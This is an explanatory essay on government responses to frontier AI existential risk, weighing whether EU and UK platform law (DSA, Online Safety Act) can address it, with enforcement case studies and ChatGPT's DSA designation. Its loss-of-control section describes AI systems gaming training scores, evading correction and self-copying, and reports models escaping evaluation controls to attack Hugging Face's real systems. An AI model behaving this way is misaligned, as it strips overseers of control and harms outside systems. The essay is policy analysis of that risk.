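# Government responses to the existential risks of frontier AI, and whether platform regulation can address them

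## What are frontier AI, existential risk and platform regulation?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are examples. Some researchers, including some who work at these companies, think that such models or their successors could kill very large numbers of people or end human control over the future. Governments have begun to regulate the models through both new laws and laws they first wrote for social networks and search engines. The older laws are called platform regulation, and it is not obvious that they can do much about such existential risks.

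### Frontier AI and what it can do in late 2026

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, such as writing text, producing software or operating a computer, whereas older AI systems did one job each. Developers make such a model by adjusting a network of numbers until it captures the patterns in very large amounts of data. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The EU's AI Act also uses "general-purpose AI model" as a legal category.

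"Frontier" is harder to define because the most advanced models keep changing. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions and finds no agreed one. The companies that signed safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 counted a model as frontier if it matched or exceeded the most advanced models of the day. Other definitions include danger as well as capability, and some critics reject the term as hype that distracts from existing harms. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a China-based international body, defines the frontier by capability rather than by a fixed threshold of size or computing power. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, because a company has to know whether a law covers it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) matches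 "frontier model" roughly to two legal categories: the "dual-use foundation models" of a 2023 White House executive order, and the AI Act's general-purpose models "with systemic risk".

Two further terms describe where the technology may be heading. Human-level AI can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people, and superintelligence can do it far better. The World Internet Conference uses a lower threshold for superintelligence, counting any system that matches the best human performance across the important domains.

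Today's models are superhuman in some fields and mediocre in others. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they surpass people at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Models are also very good at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.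 However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes. Models are weak at tasks that require judgement. When the research nonprofit METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

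How soon superintelligence could arrive depends heavily on whether AI can speed up AI research, and the evidence on this conflicts. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check this conclusion. OpenAI published more data about itself and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also estimates that its agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23%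 in March. Both findings could be right, since the two companies may differ, but regulators have little evidence for deciding which one to plan around.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or damage on a very large scale. An existential risk is, more narrowly, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed 100 million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could recover and would presumably regulate laboratories more strictly. Much safety regulation has developed this way, with each disaster prompting new rules, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to correct the rules afterwards. Official documents often fail to distinguish the two kinds of risk clearly, and laws differ in what they count as "catastrophic".

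Most accounts of how AI could cause such an outcome follow one of three paths.

**Misuse** occurs when a person or group uses a model to do harm they could not have done alone. Biological weapons are the usual concern because a pathogen spreads by itself once released. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models could help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It is unclear, according to the report, how much practical obstacles such as obtaining materials still limit attackers. Cyberattacks are the other main concern. AISI's test is directly relevant to them, but taking over a company's network would not by itself cause mass death. For that, an attacker would have to disable something like power or water supplies and keep them down.

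**Loss of control.** The danger here comes from the AI system itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that scores well, but the score never captures everything they want, so the model may learn to pursue the score instead. The training data also never covers every situation, so a model that behaved well in training may behave badly somewhere new. A capable system with the wrong goal has reasons to avoid correction, because correction would stop it from reaching that goal. It might copy itself across servers as computer worms do, acquire money, win people's trust, or plant weaknesses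 in the software it writes and exploit them later.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, based on evidence up to December 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got around their controls and attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Mother Jones* links the attack to a tendency to prioritize scoring well on evaluations over what the designers wanted, which is very close to the first failure that Bengio and colleagues had described two years earlier. People could still step in, so this was not a full loss of control. Other incidents are weaker evidence. Anthropic's models also reached outside systems during tests that year, but the World Internet Conference attributes this to test environments that people had set up incorrectly.

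**Gradual transfer of power.** People could lose power to AI gradually, without any weapon or rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers and taxpayers. If AI does the work more cheaply, that need fades, and ordinary people lose much of their leverage. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that do not, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Companies that grow rich from the process can lobby against laws that would slow it down. People might end up comfortable but with no say, or unable to meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses have outbid them for land and energy. The paper counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even without sudden mass death.

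Other writers had described parts of this scenario. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems do not need to plot for influence if people freely give it to them, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people losing control through many small decisions, each sensible because it saves time or money. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they take uninterrupted technological progress for granted, which is a large assumption. If progress stalls, or if societies notice and react, the loss of control may stop. But if the scenario is right, it poses a problem for regulators that the others do not, because there is no dangerous model to ban or guilty company to fine, and every participant may have obeyed the law.

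The likelihood of any of this is still disputed. The World Internet Conference finds that the evidence on catastrophic and existential risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement, and that the triggers for these risks are poorly understood.

### Why developers may take too much risk

Even without a law, companies have a reason to avoid destroying the world, because their owners and staff live in it. This incentive may not be enough, for two reasons.

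An AI company collects most of the profit from a risky decision but bears only a small part of the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model early earns a company $10 billion and carries a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion and early release makes sense financially. Including the executives' own lives in the calculation changes it less than one might think, because they are a handful of people out of eight billion.

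Competition also discourages caution. A developer that delays a model for six months of extra testing may find that a competitor has released something similar in the meantime, so it loses the market and the world is no safer. Bengio and colleagues write that without better safety methods, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind others who will. This pressure can affect even companies whose leaders are sincerely worried, and it gives other leaders a respectable excuse not to slow down.

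Competition also limits what outsiders can learn. Anthropic said it redacted parts of the METR study to protect information that could speed up other developers. That is a good commercial reason, and the redactions withheld evidence that governments would need to judge the danger.

Developers do invest in safety. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and OpenAI reports that the staff time it recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, with growth picking up after the Hugging Face attack. But developers' incentives still make it likely that they will take too little caution, and that voluntary caution will be weakest when the race is closest.

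### Platform regulation and other ways to regulate

Platform regulation is law that requires large online services to assess, reduce and report the risks they create. The leading example is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers search engines and online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. The duties fall on the company that runs the service, even when the harmful material comes from its users.

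The term "systemic risk" has different meanings in the DSA and the AI Act. In the DSA, it refers to harms that arise from very large online services, and in the AI Act, to large-scale harm from the most powerful models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it in a third sense, for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as lost jobs.

Lawyers separate rules that act before harm (*ex ante*) from rules that act after it (*ex post*). Requiring a driving licence is an ex ante rule, while allowing lawsuits over crashes is ex post, although the prospect of a lawsuit may also make people drive more carefully. For AI, the main ex post rule is liability, which makes a developer pay for damage it caused. The strongest ex ante rule is approval regulation, or licensing, under which a company needs a public authority's permission before it builds or releases a product. Bengio and colleagues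 want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems. They also want developers to submit safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits of risk. Regulators of aviation and medical devices already use this approach. It puts the burden of proof on the company, which matters because testing can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that one is absent.

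After-harm rules don't require anyone to predict harm, and they don't delay harmless products. But they need a victim who can sue, a cause that a court can trace and a defendant who can pay, and the worst AI scenarios may leave none of these. Before-harm rules avoid that problem, but they require governments to act on thin evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may lock in useless rules, while those that wait may be too late. The World Internet Conference would choose the approach by type of harm. It considers a quick response enough for harms that are frequent but local. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for testing, agreed limits and some means of shutting the system down before deployment. That seems right, but it assumes that someone can tell in advance which kind of harm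 a new model will cause.

A law must also attach its duties to something, and there are three obvious candidates.

- The **model**. A rule might cover every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, whatever anyone does with it. This can reach a model before it has any users. It can also miss danger that comes from elsewhere, because a modest model with the right tools and permissions may do more damage than a larger one without them.
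- The **use**. A rule might govern AI in hiring or medical diagnosis and leave the same model alone when it writes poetry. This suits harms that depend on context, and does little about a model that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands.
- The **company**. Entity-based regulation, as this is known, applies to a developer because of what it is or what it spends. It can cover research, security and internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release.

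The choice matters for cases like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test. A law about how the developer runs its experiments might have covered the attack, but a law about what customers do with a chatbot would not have.

Platform regulation applies to a service and the company that provides it, usually once the service has a great many users. Legislators designed it for companies that host other people's posts and rank their pages, but governments have begun to apply its powers to chatbots and to borrow from it when they write rules for AI models. How far can those powers address a danger that may arise before a model has any users?

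## How does platform regulation work, and has it reduced harm?

For about two decades, EU law mostly protected online services from liability for what their users posted. Under a 2000 directive, a company that hosted illegal material was not liable as long as it did not know about the material and removed it quickly once it did. Governments also could not make companies monitor everything their users posted. The DSA kept this protection from liability. Its text, published by the Council of the EU, replaces the directive's articles on liability with its own versions.

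There was a good reason for the liability shield: a site that was liable for every post would delete anything that looked risky, including a lot of lawful speech. But the rule deals with one post at a time, so it does little about the harm from a feed that shows a depressed teenager hundreds of legal videos, or from scams that a company could find on its site but prefers not to look for.

Lawmakers therefore turned to duties of care, which require a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm from its service. Keller's less flattering explanation, in *Regulating platform risk and design*, is that legislators wanted less "lawful but awful" speech, could not ban it directly, and so wrote vague rules about "design" and "risk mitigation". Each explanation is probably right for some laws and some legislators.

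These laws vary a good deal. *Online Safety Regulations Around The World* (Olaizola Rosenblat, Agrawal and Yap, 2025) surveys 26 of them in 19 jurisdictions and sorts their requirements into four kinds: content, design, transparency and procedure. Some requirements still concern particular posts. For example, a separate EU law gives hosting services one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order. The DSA's rules for the largest services, by contrast, are mainly about how a company manages risk.

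These duties leave the liability shield in place. A regulator can fine a platform that has no working system for reporting illegal posts, but MediaLaws' *Platform responsibility under the DSA and the OSA* points out that the platform may still escape liability for the posts themselves. Users can seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the duties, which is a narrower right than suing over the content.

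### The DSA's duties for very large services

The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Services report their user numbers, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates those that reach the threshold. The duties start four months after designation. If a service stays below the threshold for a whole year, the Commission must end the designation.

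The Commission had designated 28 services by the end of August 2026 (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*). The newest three include ChatGPT, which the Commission classifies as a search engine. Cnews.cz's *EU považuje ChatGPT za vyhledávač, bude jej přísněji regulovat* gives the full list, which includes YouTube (416.6 million EU users), Wikipedia, Google Maps, the clothes retailer Zalando and several pornography sites. Many of the rules are general because the same set has to work for all of these services.

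At least once a year, each company must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that arise from its service's design or use. The law names four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression
- harm to elections, public debate and public security
- harm to public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being, along with gender-based violence

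The company must consider how likely and severe each risk is, and how its recommendation, moderation and advertising systems affect it. It must also assess these risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. This rule applies before harm occurs, but it is fairly weak because the company does not need anyone's permission to launch the feature once it has done the assessment.

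The company must then reduce the risks it has found, using measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The law suggests some, such as redesigning features, hiring more moderators, checking users' ages or labelling deepfakes, but largely leaves the choice to the company. It sets no limit on the amount of harm, such as a maximum number of scam advertisements per million users, so a company and a regulator can look at the same results and disagree about whether the company has done enough.

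The company pays an outside organisation to audit its compliance once a year. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, the auditor may not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gives one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". After any opinion other than "positive", the company has a month to adopt a plan that sets out its response to the auditor's recommendations. It may reject them, but it has to explain why.

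Regulators can demand data and make a company explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to internal data, but only to study systemic risks in the EU. The company must also publish its risk assessment results, its mitigation measures and the audit report. It may redact confidential passages, but it must send regulators the complete version and its reasons for the redactions. A similar rule would be useful for frontier AI because it would let regulators read passages like the ones Anthropic redacted from METR's study.

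The DSA also has an emergency procedure for serious threats to public security or public health. On the recommendation of a joint board of national regulators, the Commission can order very large services to assess whether they are contributing to the threat and to act if they are, though the company chooses the specific measures. The order lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

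### Investigations and penalties

The Commission alone enforces these special duties, while national regulators handle most of the DSA's other rules. The companies pay for the Commission's supervision through an annual fee, which the law caps at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income.

An investigation usually begins with requests for documents. The Commission can also inspect offices, order access to databases and algorithms, and interview people who consent. If it suspects a breach, it sends the company preliminary findings. The company can see the case file and has at least 14 days to reply.

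The Commission can then drop the case, accept promises from the company and make them legally binding, or issue a non-compliance decision. With a non-compliance decision, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also fine a company up to 1% for supplying false information. If a company continues to disobey, the Commission can impose further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it does so.

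A company that has broken the special duties for very large services must also write an action plan that includes another independent audit. The board of national regulators has a month to give its opinion, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether the plan is good enough.

The Commission can order temporary measures if users face an urgent risk of serious damage. It can also ask a national regulator to have a service blocked, but only if every other power has failed and the breach is causing serious harm and involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A court has to agree, and each order lasts four weeks. Legislators deliberately made blocking difficult because cutting off a social network silences millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

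### The UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Markets Act

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 has similar aims but no equivalent of the 45 million threshold. It covers search services and services that let users share content with each other, whatever their size, and scales the duties to the provider's size and capacity. A foreign service can fall under the Act because it poses a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK, even if it does not target British customers. The DSA has no similar provision, according to MediaLaws. The provision is an interesting precedent for AI because it allows a service to be regulated for the risk it poses, regardless of how many users it has.

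Companies must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, run proportionate systems to prevent this, and protect children from some legal content too. They are liable for bad processes, not for individual posts. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, writes codes of practice, and following a code counts as evidence that a company has met the corresponding duty. This gives companies more certainty than the DSA's general standards, but a code can only address dangers that Ofcom already understands.

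Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The largest fines in the Act's first year were all for failing to introduce highly effective age checks, and Ofcom has also penalised companies that did not answer its requests for information. The Commission's child protection cases were still pending when MediaLaws compared the two in 2026. Part of the reason may be that age checks are easy to enforce, since an official can open a website and see whether it has one. It is much harder to find out whether children see less pornography as a result, because they can move to another site or borrow an adult's account.

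The EU's Digital Markets Act, often mentioned alongside the DSA, is a competition law. It gives the most powerful digital companies, known as gatekeepers, a list of things they must and must not do. For example, they may have to make their services work with those of rivals, which Keller cites as a way to regulate design without regulating speech. The main obligations do not depend on a company's own assessment of risk, because legislators have already decided which conduct is harmful. Breaches of such a law should be easier to prove, but legislators must know in advance what to forbid.

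### What the Commission has enforced

By early December 2026, the European Commission had opened more than a dozen DSA proceedings and reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases, according to *Soziale Medien*, a German newspaper report from inSüdthüringen. It had fined three companies a total of €870 million. It also closed a case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta promised to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The Commission gave Meta four months to make these changes, according to its *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

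The first fine, of €120 million, went to the social network X in December 2025. It was for deception and lack of transparency, not for how X managed systemic risk. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the three violations. X sold anonymous subscribers a blue "verified" checkmark that looked like the one Twitter had given to people whose identity it had confirmed. Its public archive of advertisements was inaccessible, and it restricted researchers' access to public data. The Commission calculated that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for verified status. It addressed the decision to Elon Musk personally as well as to three companies he controls.

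The two later fines matter more for the question of risk, because they punished bad risk management. Both went to Chinese-owned online marketplaces.

AliExpress received the largest fine so far, €550 million, in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*, the company had not realistically compared its number of moderators with their workload, and had overlooked how its own recommendation and advertising systems promoted illegal products. It had also relied on a single measure that did not show whether illegal listings were appearing or returning in altered form. Counterfeits, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics stayed on sale for weeks after being flagged, and sellers kept trading after AliExpress had penalised them. AliExpress called the decision disproportionate and said it had a "sound risk management framework" (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After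 Record AliExpress Fine*).

Temu's assessment had the simpler fault of relying on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu. The Commission bought products from Temu to test them, and Mondaq's *European Commission Fines Temu €200 Million For Breaching The Digital Services Act* reports that many of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys posed medium to high risks, including parts that could come off and suffocate a child. The Commission concluded that Temu had seriously underestimated how often its customers would come across illegal goods.

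In December 2026 the Commission made a similar accusation against Meta over scam advertisements. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta had named such scams as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments for Facebook and Instagram, and that the risk stayed largely the same throughout. The Commission says Meta did not look closely enough at advertisements that use AI-generated images of famous people to promote fake investments, and did too little about fake accounts that post scams in bulk. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers and share warning signs with banks, among other measures. Meta rejects the findings, which are preliminary.

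These cases show that a large company can complete the whole annual procedure and still miss, or fail to reduce, a risk that outsiders could find by ordering a few toys. They are not a representative sample of risk assessments, because the Commission investigates companies it already suspects. The other two dozen or so services may do better.

It is not clear that the independent audits catch such failures, as they should. Much of the evidence in these cases came from elsewhere, such as the Commission's own test purchases and, in the X case, material from civil society groups. Auditors also have some reason to be lenient, because the companies they audit choose and pay them, even if the fee does not depend on the result. A "positive" opinion means only that the company complied with its duties. Those duties set no target for harm, so a service could pass its audit even if its users were no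 safer than the year before.

### How long enforcement takes

| Case | Course of the case | Result by 5 December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: checkmarks, advertising archive, data for researchers | About two years from start to decision | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* |
| Temu: risk assessment | Opened 2024; preliminary findings July 2025 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | Mondaq, Jahangir |
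| AliExpress: risk assessment and mitigation | Preliminary findings June 2025 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | Mondaq |
| Meta: tools for reporting illegal content | Preliminary findings October 2025 | Binding commitments, November 2026 | European Commission |
| Meta: scam advertisements | Opened April 2024; preliminary findings December 2026 | Undecided | *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* |

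The scam case took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings, and Meta can still contest them before any final decision. The problem can also continue after a fine. AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit its action plan, and the board and the Commission then each had a month to consider it. On that timetable, the Commission could approve the remedy about 18 months after it first told the company what was wrong.

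Critics have repeatedly accused the Commission of being too hesitant. The Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court, so it must prove its cases carefully, and that its aim is to improve services, not to hand out fines. This defence is reasonable, because a fine that judges later cancelled would do the DSA more harm than a late one, and these are the first cases under a new law. The Commission reduced AliExpress's fine partly because the law was so new, and later cases may go faster.

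Alaphilippe, of the research group EU DisinfoLab, considers the X case strong, diligent and a good illustration of what the DSA is for, but he criticises how the Commission handled the decision. The Commission announced the fine in a press release on a Friday afternoon and did not publish the decision itself. The public could read it only because a US House committee hostile to the DSA released it in January 2026. When EU DisinfoLab asked why the Commission had not published it, the Commission answered that publication might make companies less willing to cooperate. Withholding decisions makes it harder for other companies to learn what the law requires of them.

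For most platform harms, slow enforcement is still worthwhile because it can protect future shoppers. But AI developers move faster than this enforcement does. The doubling OpenAI reported in its agents' success at research tasks took less time than any of the fines in the table.

### The cost to lawful speech

Another objection is that these laws push companies to delete posts that should stay up. A company that has to reduce a vaguely defined risk, and may lose 6% of its turnover for getting it wrong, is safer deleting more posts.

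Keller tested this by asking a version of ChatGPT customised for platform regulation how to comply with the DSA. To address risks to civic debate and public security, it recommended action against "harmful" content, a term that in EU debates includes legal speech. It also recommended proactive monitoring, although EU law forbids governments to require general monitoring. This is weak evidence about the law, since chatbots make mistakes and this one omitted the 45 million user threshold. But Keller found the answers plausible and worries that a nervous compliance department might well reach the same ones.

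Politicians can make this worse. In 2024 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, wrote to X demanding that it mitigate risks from its interview with Donald Trump. Civil society groups protested, and other parts of the Commission publicly criticised him. Keller had believed until then that the DSA regulated systems, not speech, and describes that faith as "deeply shaken".

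In the EU's public database of moderation decisions, very large services had recorded about 33.2 billion decisions based on their own terms of service by August 2025, and only 14.6 million based on illegality. Companies' own rules can ban legal material, so regulators have little say over most of what platforms prohibit. However, the figures do not show that the DSA caused platforms to rely on their own rules. Platforms enforced such rules worldwide long before the DSA existed, and a lot of what they remove is spam.

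Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues would keep removal duties for content that is clearly illegal, or that the law defines very precisely, and rely more on disclosure, audits and access for researchers. They also recommend that an independent agency enforce the rules. The Breton affair is a good argument for independent enforcement, because the Commission is both a political body and a regulator.

### Has harm fallen?

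Meta says it took down more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The other 8%, nearly 13 million, stayed up until someone complained, and the total excludes any that Meta never found. The total could also rise simply because scammers post more. Removal counts don't show how many scams users see or how much money they lose, which matter more to them. The European Commission's investigation found that scam advertisements had received billions of views in the EU, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

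The evidence on whether platform regulation has reduced harm is thin and not very encouraging. According to the Commission, Meta's scam problem was about the same after four rounds of risk assessment. In July 2026 the national regulators' board listed illegal products on marketplaces among the most persistent systemic risks, partly because banned sellers return under new names. In November the Commission issued new preliminary findings on the safety measures of Temu, which had already been fined for its risk assessment. According to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had not increased its number of human moderators in line with its listings, and it punished individual stores instead of the traders behind them, so a trader who lost one store could keep selling through another.

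This evidence does not prove that the DSA has failed. AI has made scams cheaper to produce, so a risk that stayed level might have grown without the law. The Temu findings may partly describe conditions from before the fine. Some of the more ambitious cases are recent. The Commission has objected to personalised recommendations and video autoplay on Instagram and Facebook because it thinks they are addictive, and in November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its main feed, as Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported. If those cases lead to redesigned feeds, they could affect users far more than another transparency report would.

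A single round of test purchases can prove that a company underestimated a risk, but it cannot show whether the risk is falling. The Commission could find out without much difficulty by repeating its Temu test every year, buying the same kinds of chargers and toys from the same marketplaces and from a few that fall below the DSA's threshold. If the failure rate dropped faster on the regulated services, that would be evidence that the DSA makes people safer.

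## What changes when platform law is applied to ChatGPT?

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot subject to the DSA's strictest duties. Until then, the category contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) compares this with 119 million for Bing and 364 million for Google. The companies reported these figures themselves, and the Commission does not vouch for their counting methods.

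The decision took ten months. OpenAI reported 120.4 million search users in October 2025, and the Commission then began an assessment (Euronews, 2025). The Commission aimed to finish by the end of March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, and missed that date by five months. ChatGPT was far above the user threshold throughout, but it was harder to decide whether a chatbot is a search engine.

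### Is a chatbot a search engine?

The DSA covers intermediaries, meaning services that carry or store other people's information. A host stores what users give it, at their request. An online platform is a host that also spreads this material to the public, as Reddit does. A search engine lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT fits none of these definitions neatly, because it writes its own answers.

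Lawyers noticed the problem soon after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) argued that a model's developer is not a host, because users request the text but do not provide it. They also cited a ruling by the EU's top court that a host can lose its protected status if it promotes users' material instead of staying neutral. A service that writes the material goes further than promoting it. They proposed extending the DSA's main moderation rules to large generative models, so that individuals and expert organisations known as trusted flaggers could report illegal output to the developer. For other dangers, they wanted to regulate high-risk uses, not the underlying model.

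Legislators did not adopt this proposal. As late as September 2025, *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) expected most generative AI products to fall outside the top tier because they do not publish information as platforms do. The Commission avoided this problem by treating ChatGPT as a search engine, since a service can be a search engine without publishing users' posts.

There is a good textual case for treating ChatGPT as a search engine when it searches the web. It looks up live websites and links to some of them, and a composed answer is a result in "any format". A recital in the AI Act (explanatory text before the law's articles) expressly describes chatbots that work as search engines. Google and Bing now put AI-written summaries in their results, so it would be odd to regulate them and exempt ChatGPT. OpenAI seemed to accept the label. *Large Language Models as Search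 Engines* (2025) notes that the company had already taken steps to comply with the DSA on that basis.

The case for treating ChatGPT as a search engine is weaker when it answers without searching. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that a model trained on much of the internet retrieves knowledge from its parameters much as a search engine retrieves pages from an index, so the law should also count users who get answers this way. This stretches the definition a long way, since a model answering from its parameters is not searching any websites. Lorente and Gardhouse also say that 46% of ChatGPT queries use search, but they cite a Forbes column about company culture, so the figure deserves caution.

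The Commission avoided this argument by calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service", an AI system that responds to prompts "including by searching the web". Lorente and Gardhouse had used "hybrid" to mean a search engine that is also an online platform. They pointed to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files and can publish to every registered user. Custom GPTs look a lot like user posts, but the Commission did not designate ChatGPT as a platform, so it is unclear how closely OpenAI must examine them.

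It is also unclear whether the duties cover ordinary conversations. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that only some of its users use search. There are precedents for a narrow reading, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking component and not its messaging, and WhatsApp for its public Channels feature. But the law also requires a company to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one. This matters a great deal because a teenager could talk to ChatGPT about suicide for hours without triggering a web search.

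As of February 2026, no court had ruled on how the definition applies to generative AI, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argued for designation. A court could still narrow or reject the Commission's reading.

### What OpenAI must do by January 2027

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* sets OpenAI's deadline at four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, which cannot be right because it is only three months after the announcement. PPC Land gave the end of December.

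ChatGPT already had to follow the DSA's general rules for search engines. By the deadline, OpenAI must also begin the risk assessments, mitigation measures and yearly audits that the DSA requires of other very large services, and assess major new features before launch. It must publish an archive of ChatGPT's advertisements, which began appearing in Europe in August 2026. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data, and other researchers can collect public data from ChatGPT's interface.

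The Commission will supervise OpenAI together with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because the company's EU establishment is in Ireland. Verfassungsblog cites estimates ranging from $150 million to €260 million a year for one large platform's compliance costs.

The assessment before launch could be the most useful of these duties for frontier AI. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, explains that companies must send these assessments to regulators and publish them. If putting a more capable model into ChatGPT counts as a new feature with a critical impact, OpenAI would have to set out the risks before each European launch. It ought to count, because a model upgrade can change what the service can do far more than a new button would. But the law's term is "functionalities", and OpenAI could argue that a better model performs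 the same functions.

Researchers may at first get less data than they hope for. Most conversations with ChatGPT are private, so there is little public data to collect. Access to internal data requires a regulator's approval, and applicants withdrew six of the eight requests that Germany's regulator had received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land.

### Harms to users and public debate

The DSA's risk categories fit many of the harms people already blame on chatbots. The law covers effects on minors and on mental well-being, and the European Board for Digital Services lists AI chatbots among the concerns for both. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a case, first reported by the New York Times, in which ChatGPT reinforced a vulnerable man's delusions and encouraged him to stop his medication and take more ketamine. If the duties cover ordinary chat, OpenAI will have to assess how often such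 cases occur and show what it has done about them.

Platform law also clearly covers risks to elections. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) tell very large services how to reduce these risks, and *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines treat both making and spreading AI-generated content as sources of risk. Lorente and Gardhouse also worry that people may gradually lose the habit of checking information, because ChatGPT gives one fluent answer while a search engine offers several sources to compare.

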